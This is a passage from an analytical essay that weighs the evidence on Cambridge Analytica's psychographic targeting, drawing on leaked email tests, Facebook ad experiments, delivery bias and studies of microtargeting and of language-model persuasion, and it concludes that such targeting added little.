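A person who appeared in all five datasets would have about 4,100 data points, and no dataset in the table covers more than 160 million people. The ICO concluded that the marketing "may have been an exaggeration". According to Wylie, even these totals overstate what the company had, because most of the commercial records were blank. Many fields had an entry for only 2% to 5% of voters.

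SCL matched Kogan's scores to voters, predicted their partisanship, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertising. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, but it found evidence that the company had used similar models, based partly on predicted personality, with data from the Republican National Committee. Kogan told MPs that SCL had admitted using his data for Cruz. He thought SCL was unlikely to have used it for Trump, because he had heard that the Cruz team was unhappy with the product and because Facebook was pressing SCL to delete the data.

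### Laterza's case against Sumpter

Laterza argues that Sumpter tested the wrong thing. Cambridge Analytica used personality in only some of its models, alongside location, census, credit and other data. It also ran focus groups, sent researchers into people's homes and adjusted advertisements based on people's responses. If an audience clicks more often on a button of a certain colour, a campaign can use that colour without knowing why it works. Laterza therefore wants to judge the company's methods together.

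This is a fair objection to Sumpter's claim that the company had nothing to do with Trump's victory, but it does little to defend psychographic targeting. If the company helped Trump through ordinary data and trial and error, it used methods that were also available to other campaigns, whereas personality targeting was supposed to set it apart.

Laterza also suggests that the company had much more data than Sumpter's student dataset contained, and perhaps better data, so its predictions may have been more accurate. Kogan's account is close to a direct test of this. He had at least ten times as many people to train his model on as Sumpter did, and it was no more accurate than Sumpter's.

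The commercial data might have added something, but here one of Laterza's main witnesses is against him. Wylie told Parliament that, according to internal reports, these data had no strong relationship with "nuanced constructs" such as personality and contained too little information for psychological targeting. (Wylie was arguing that the company must have relied on the Facebook data, so he had a reason to stress this.)

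None of this evidence undermines Sumpter's narrower claim that a model based on Likes predicts an individual's personality poorly. Kogan reported about the same accuracy for the real model, and nothing in the ICO's findings suggests that the company had a much better one.

### The leaked email tests

Weak predictions could still have been useful if the company knew which messages to match to them. Documents that Kaiser leaked in 2020, which Laterza describes, show that it tried to match messages to personality. In 2014 it worked for the super PAC of John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.) In North Carolina, the company showed young, highly neurotic women advertisements about the government's failures on national security. A more conscientious and agreeable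 group of men and women saw advertisements that presented national security as a family issue. The groups also differed in age, sex and the issues they cared about, so a difference in their responses would not have shown that personality mattered.

An internal Cambridge Analytica report from November 2016 describes two email campaigns that the company used to test its personality scores. The report covers its work for Make America Number One, a super PAC funded mainly by Robert Mercer, which paid the company about $5.6 million to campaign against Hillary Clinton.

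In one of two email campaigns, Cambridge Analytica tested a subject line designed to reassure worriers, "Preserve Freedom and Overcome Hillary's Candidacy". It sent the email to a group with high neuroticism scores and a group without them, and the neurotic group opened it 20% more often. In the other campaign, it wrote only to people with high neuroticism scores and compared three kinds of subject line. Fearful ones, such as "Electing Hillary destroys our nation", got 10% more opens than generic ones and 20% more than reassuring ones, such as "Calm the storm, stop Hillary". The company concluded that the campaigns demonstrated "the effectiveness of psychographic profiling for enhancing email marketing campaigns".

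They don't. Matching works only if the best message for neurotic people differs from the best message for everyone else, or at least has a bigger advantage among them. To find out, the company needed to send different messages to both groups, and it left out two of the necessary combinations:

| | Reassuring | Fearful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High neuroticism | tested | tested | tested |
| Others | tested | not tested | not tested |

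If 12% of the neurotic group and 10% of the others opened the reassuring email, the neurotic group's rate would be 20% higher. But that would not show that matching emails to personality worked if the two groups would have opened any email from the super PAC at those same rates. The groups may have differed in age, sex or interest in politics, which could all affect how often people open campaign emails. This is especially likely if Hindman is right that the personality scores were largely relabeled demographics. He writes that the predictions that identified people with low openness and high neuroticism could just as accurately have been described as identifying less educated older Republican men.

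Comparing the three subject lines avoids this problem if the company assigned them at random, because all the recipients were supposed to be neurotic. But the comparison can't show that fear works *better* on neurotic people than on other people. Fearful subject lines may get more opens from everybody, in which case the campaign should send them to everybody and doesn't need the personality scores.

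Together, the two results also show that reassurance, which the company had designed for neurotic people, did worse with them than no emotional appeal. For every 100 opens that generic subject lines got, fearful ones got 110 and reassuring ones about 92. Someone who had seen only the comparison between groups would have picked the least effective of the three approaches.

Even a properly designed test of this kind would have measured only whether people opened an email. Voters see the subject line before they read the message, and they can open an email out of curiosity, annoyance or long-standing dislike of Clinton. An alarming subject line might be opened most often by people who had already decided to vote against her. To learn whether the emails changed votes, the company would have had to withhold them from a random group and compare that group with the recipients, using a survey to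 measure persuasion and voting records to check whether people voted.

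## Experiments on whether tailored messages change votes

Cambridge Analytica's email tests never sent both kinds of message to both kinds of people. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three campaigns of real Facebook ads that reached more than 3.5 million people in all. In two of them, both kinds of people saw both kinds of ad. Kogan had adapted research on Likes by two members of the team, Kosinski and Stillwell. The ads were for make-up and phone games, so the results don't bear directly on votes, but they are the best-known evidence that matching a message to a personality can change what people do.

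### Make-up for introverts

Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers searched the myPersonality data for Likes whose fans had unusually high or low average scores on a trait. Fans of "Stargate" and "Computers", for example, tended to be introverts, and fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. The researchers then targeted each person based on a single Like, without calculating anyone's personality score.

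The largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. One ad for extraverts showed a woman dancing, while one for introverts showed a woman at a mirror with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Both audiences saw both kinds of ad, and the campaign led to 390 purchases among 3.1 million women. This table gives the purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
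|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Each audience bought more after seeing the ads designed for it. Overall, women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one (15.1 purchases per 100,000 women compared with 9.8). Matching therefore produced one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women, or about 84 in total. Matching did not change the number of clicks.

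People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*, Andrews (2018) quotes Kosinski calling psychological targeting "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". In *Four and a half reasons not to worry*, the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump counted about 100 extra purchases from 1.5 million people. She expected votes to be even harder to change, because many Americans identify more strongly with their party than with their beauty routine.

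The 54% gain is also measured against a strange alternative, showing everyone the wrong ad. An advertiser who knew nothing about personality would show everyone the same ad. If the two audiences were the same size, showing everyone the ads for introverts would have brought in 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 for matching, so matching would have raised purchases by 11%.

In a campaign for a crossword app, matching the ads to people's openness raised installations by 31%, but all of the benefit came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the ad meant for the other group (0.54% against 0.48%, a difference that could easily be chance). Showing everyone the low-openness ad, which was about settling in with an old favourite, would have worked about as well as matching.

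The last campaign compared a puzzle game's usual action-packed ad with a calmer one, but only among people who were likely to be introverted. The calmer ad got more installations, 0.37% against 0.32%. Without extraverts for comparison, the calmer ad may simply have appealed more to people in general, which is also the problem with Cambridge Analytica's fearful subject lines. However, Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

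These campaigns used extraversion and openness, the traits that Likes predict best. Van der Linden, citing the study's appendix, reports that well-chosen Likes could identify openness with up to 82% accuracy, but agreeableness with only about 61%. Accuracy also trades off against reach, because fewer people have Liked all the pages on a longer list.

### Did Facebook choose the buyers?

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses a target audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. It holds an auction for each ad space and favours ads that it predicts the user will respond to. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. If Facebook showed the ads matched to personality to people who were more likely to buy, those ads would sell more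 even if their wording had no effect.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had already shown that the effect on purchases remained after controlling for age. The pattern in the table also supports their reply, because an algorithm that only found better customers for one of the ads would raise that ad's sales in both audiences. To produce the whole pattern, it would have to find better customers for each ad in the audience that matched it. This is possible, since the algorithm is designed to predict who will respond to which ad.

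Gordon later worked with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, to measure how common the problem is. Their paper, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared versions of a campaign. Of the comparisons of user characteristics between versions, 25% showed a statistically significant difference. If the versions had reached similar people, about 5% would have done so by chance. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, the figure was the expected 5%.

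The differences disappeared when advertisers set up every version identically and restricted Facebook's choices, but only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest conditions. The tests are all from 2025, so they can't show what happened in Matz and colleagues' campaigns. But they show that the objection was reasonable and that controlling for age and gender may not be enough, because the audiences also differed in the much richer profiles Facebook uses to place ads.

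If Facebook's delivery system caused part of the effect, psychographic targeting can't be credited with all of it, since every advertiser on Facebook could use that system. The distinction might not matter to a campaign manager, because anyone who buys the ad gets Facebook's delivery too.

### From purchases to politics

Commercial targeting clearly helps businesses find buyers. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had some Facebook users install a browser extension that replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones, and clicks fell sharply. But a shop can succeed by finding people who already want what it sells, while a campaign trying to persuade has to find people who don't yet want its candidate and change their minds.

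Van der Linden describes a study in which the psychologist Lee de Wit gave about 400 British supporters of remaining in the European Union a personality questionnaire and then arguments for leaving. Those who got arguments that matched their personality found them more credible and said they were more likely to vote for a party that made those arguments.

In a 2020 Dutch study, researchers built an imitation social network and used what 230 people wrote there to identify 75 introverts and 81 extraverts. Those who saw an advertisement for the Dutch green party matched to their personality rated their likelihood of voting for it about 35% higher. Van der Linden calls this "clear causal evidence" that political microtargeting works, at least in a semi-realistic setting. But the ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, where a 35% rise could mean going from 3 to 4, the midpoint. It doesn't mean that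 35% more people would vote for the party, and 156 people is a small sample for estimating such an effect.

Other experiments ask people how persuasive they find an ad. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* found slightly higher ratings for political ads that matched people's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* drew on 1,552 political messages that had run on Facebook in the UK. People still rated ads that matched their openness as more persuasive when a pop-up warned them about the targeting. But somebody can think an ad is well made and still vote for the other side, so I wouldn't treat these ratings as a measure of how people vote.

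Political scientists have mostly been more sceptical. According to Harukawa (2021), a large study of presidential campaign ads by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found small effects that varied little between kinds of people. Targeting can add little if everyone responds to an ad in much the same way. However, Harukawa's own experiment during the 2020 election, *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, found that targeting negative ads had an effect among unaligned voters who had not yet voted.

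*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin and colleagues, provides the most useful comparison for a campaign. MIT News describes the experiment in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or no ad.

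Targeting was up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If that ad had raised support by 2 percentage points, targeting would have raised it by up to 3.4. But the whole gain came from using one characteristic, such as party affiliation, and adding more, such as age, ideology and moral values, didn't help. The benefit also differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

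Campaigns have less reason to buy personality scores because they already know or can estimate most voters' party. Kris-Stella Trump notes that the Big Five personality traits explain only about 5% of the variation in people's political orientation, and argues that even accurate scores would add very little to data on partisanship.

Tappin and colleagues also used data to work out which ad suited whom, whereas Nix's gun advertisements relied on a theory about what neurotic or agreeable people respond to. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some ads were more persuasive than others, but common theories of persuasion helped little in predicting which.

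### Messages written by language models

Cambridge Analytica could write only a limited number of versions of an advertisement. Personalisation should be most likely to work with a language model, because it can write a different version for every voter.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, researchers gave GPT-4 political and demographic facts about each reader. Its tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for its best untargeted message. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is no evidence that tailoring helped. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither tailoring them nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

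*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a much smaller benefit. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

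Conversations with the strongest models shifted opinion by about 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message from the same kind of model shifted it by about 7, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), even though the models had information such as people's initial opinions and their reasons for them. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

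These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at tailoring. The study also didn't use Big Five scores. Still, tailoring a message to a person's own explanation of an opinion seems a more promising way to change it than tailoring to an estimate of their neuroticism.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare. Matching appears much more effective when compared with a deliberately mismatched message than with the best single message for everyone. Results also depend on the outcome measured, since it is easier to change a click or a rating than an opinion about a well-known candidate. Some of the favourable studies measured personality with a questionnaire, which a campaign can't do for a whole electorate. At the 60% accuracy that Sumpter found, losses among the 40 people in every 100 who get the wrong message cancel out most of the gains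 among the other 60, leaving a fifth of the benefit of perfect matching.

### Could a small effect have decided 2016?

Laterza argues that a small effect would have been enough to decide the election. Trump's victory depended on about 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Cambridge Analytica's internal report describes a project aimed at about 9 million voters. Laterza also accuses Sumpter of being inconsistent about the Facebook turnout experiment, which Sumpter praises in *Outnumbered*.

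In an experiment that Robert Bond and colleagues published in 2012, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message with polling-place information, a button to say they had voted, and the faces of friends who had already pressed it. Two other groups of about 600,000 users each saw either the message without the faces or no message. The researchers estimated that the version with faces brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

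Laterza is right that Sumpter can't treat a small effect as important in one chapter and assume in another that small effects don't matter. But the experiment is poor evidence for psychographic targeting. Its message wasn't tailored to personality and encouraged people to vote without favouring a candidate, and much of its estimated effect spread through friendships. The direct effect was one extra voter per 1,000 people who saw the message. At that rate, showing it to 9 million people would add 9,000 voters across the whole country, not all of whom would vote for Trump.

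The calculation behind Laterza's argument is simple:

net votes moved = voters reached × extra effect of tailoring

If the company reached all 9 million voters and tailoring won over an extra 0.43% of them, using the figure from Hackenburg and colleagues, that would be 38,700 votes. If each of those voters switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would change by 77,400, because each switch takes one vote from her and adds one to him. That is close to the 80,000 in Laterza's argument.

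But the 9 million voters lived all over the country. If 1 million of them were in the three decisive states, the same effect would move 4,300 votes there and change the gap by 8,600. The 0.43 was also a change in points on an opinion scale, measured right after a conversation with a chatbot. Nobody knows how many votes a shift of that size would change, or how much of it an online ad could produce.

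Almost every input needed to estimate the effect of Cambridge Analytica's tailoring is missing. The report names ten states for special attention, including Michigan and Pennsylvania but not Wisconsin, and Laterza calls its details of the target audience sketchy. Losing only Michigan and Pennsylvania would have left Trump with 270 electoral votes, exactly enough to win if every elector voted as pledged. It isn't known how many people in each state noticed the ads, how many votes the ads changed, or how much tailoring them to personality added. Tailoring could even have lost votes if the company chose the wrong messages, as it seems to have done with its reassuring emails.

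Laterza asks why Cambridge Analytica could not have moved a few tens of thousands of votes. Perhaps it did, but the same question could be asked about anything else that reached millions of voters, including the Facebook ads on which the Trump campaign says it spent $100 million. A small influence can more easily decide a close election, but the closeness isn't evidence that any particular influence existed.

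There is some direct evidence on Facebook ads and turnout in 2016, though it isn't specific to Cambridge Analytica. *On Wisconsin* reports that a team led by Young Mie Kim recruited more than 10,000 Americans to install an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the election. People who saw ads discouraging them from voting were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who didn't. But advertisers aim such ads at people they think might stay at home, and many of those people would have stayed at home anyway.
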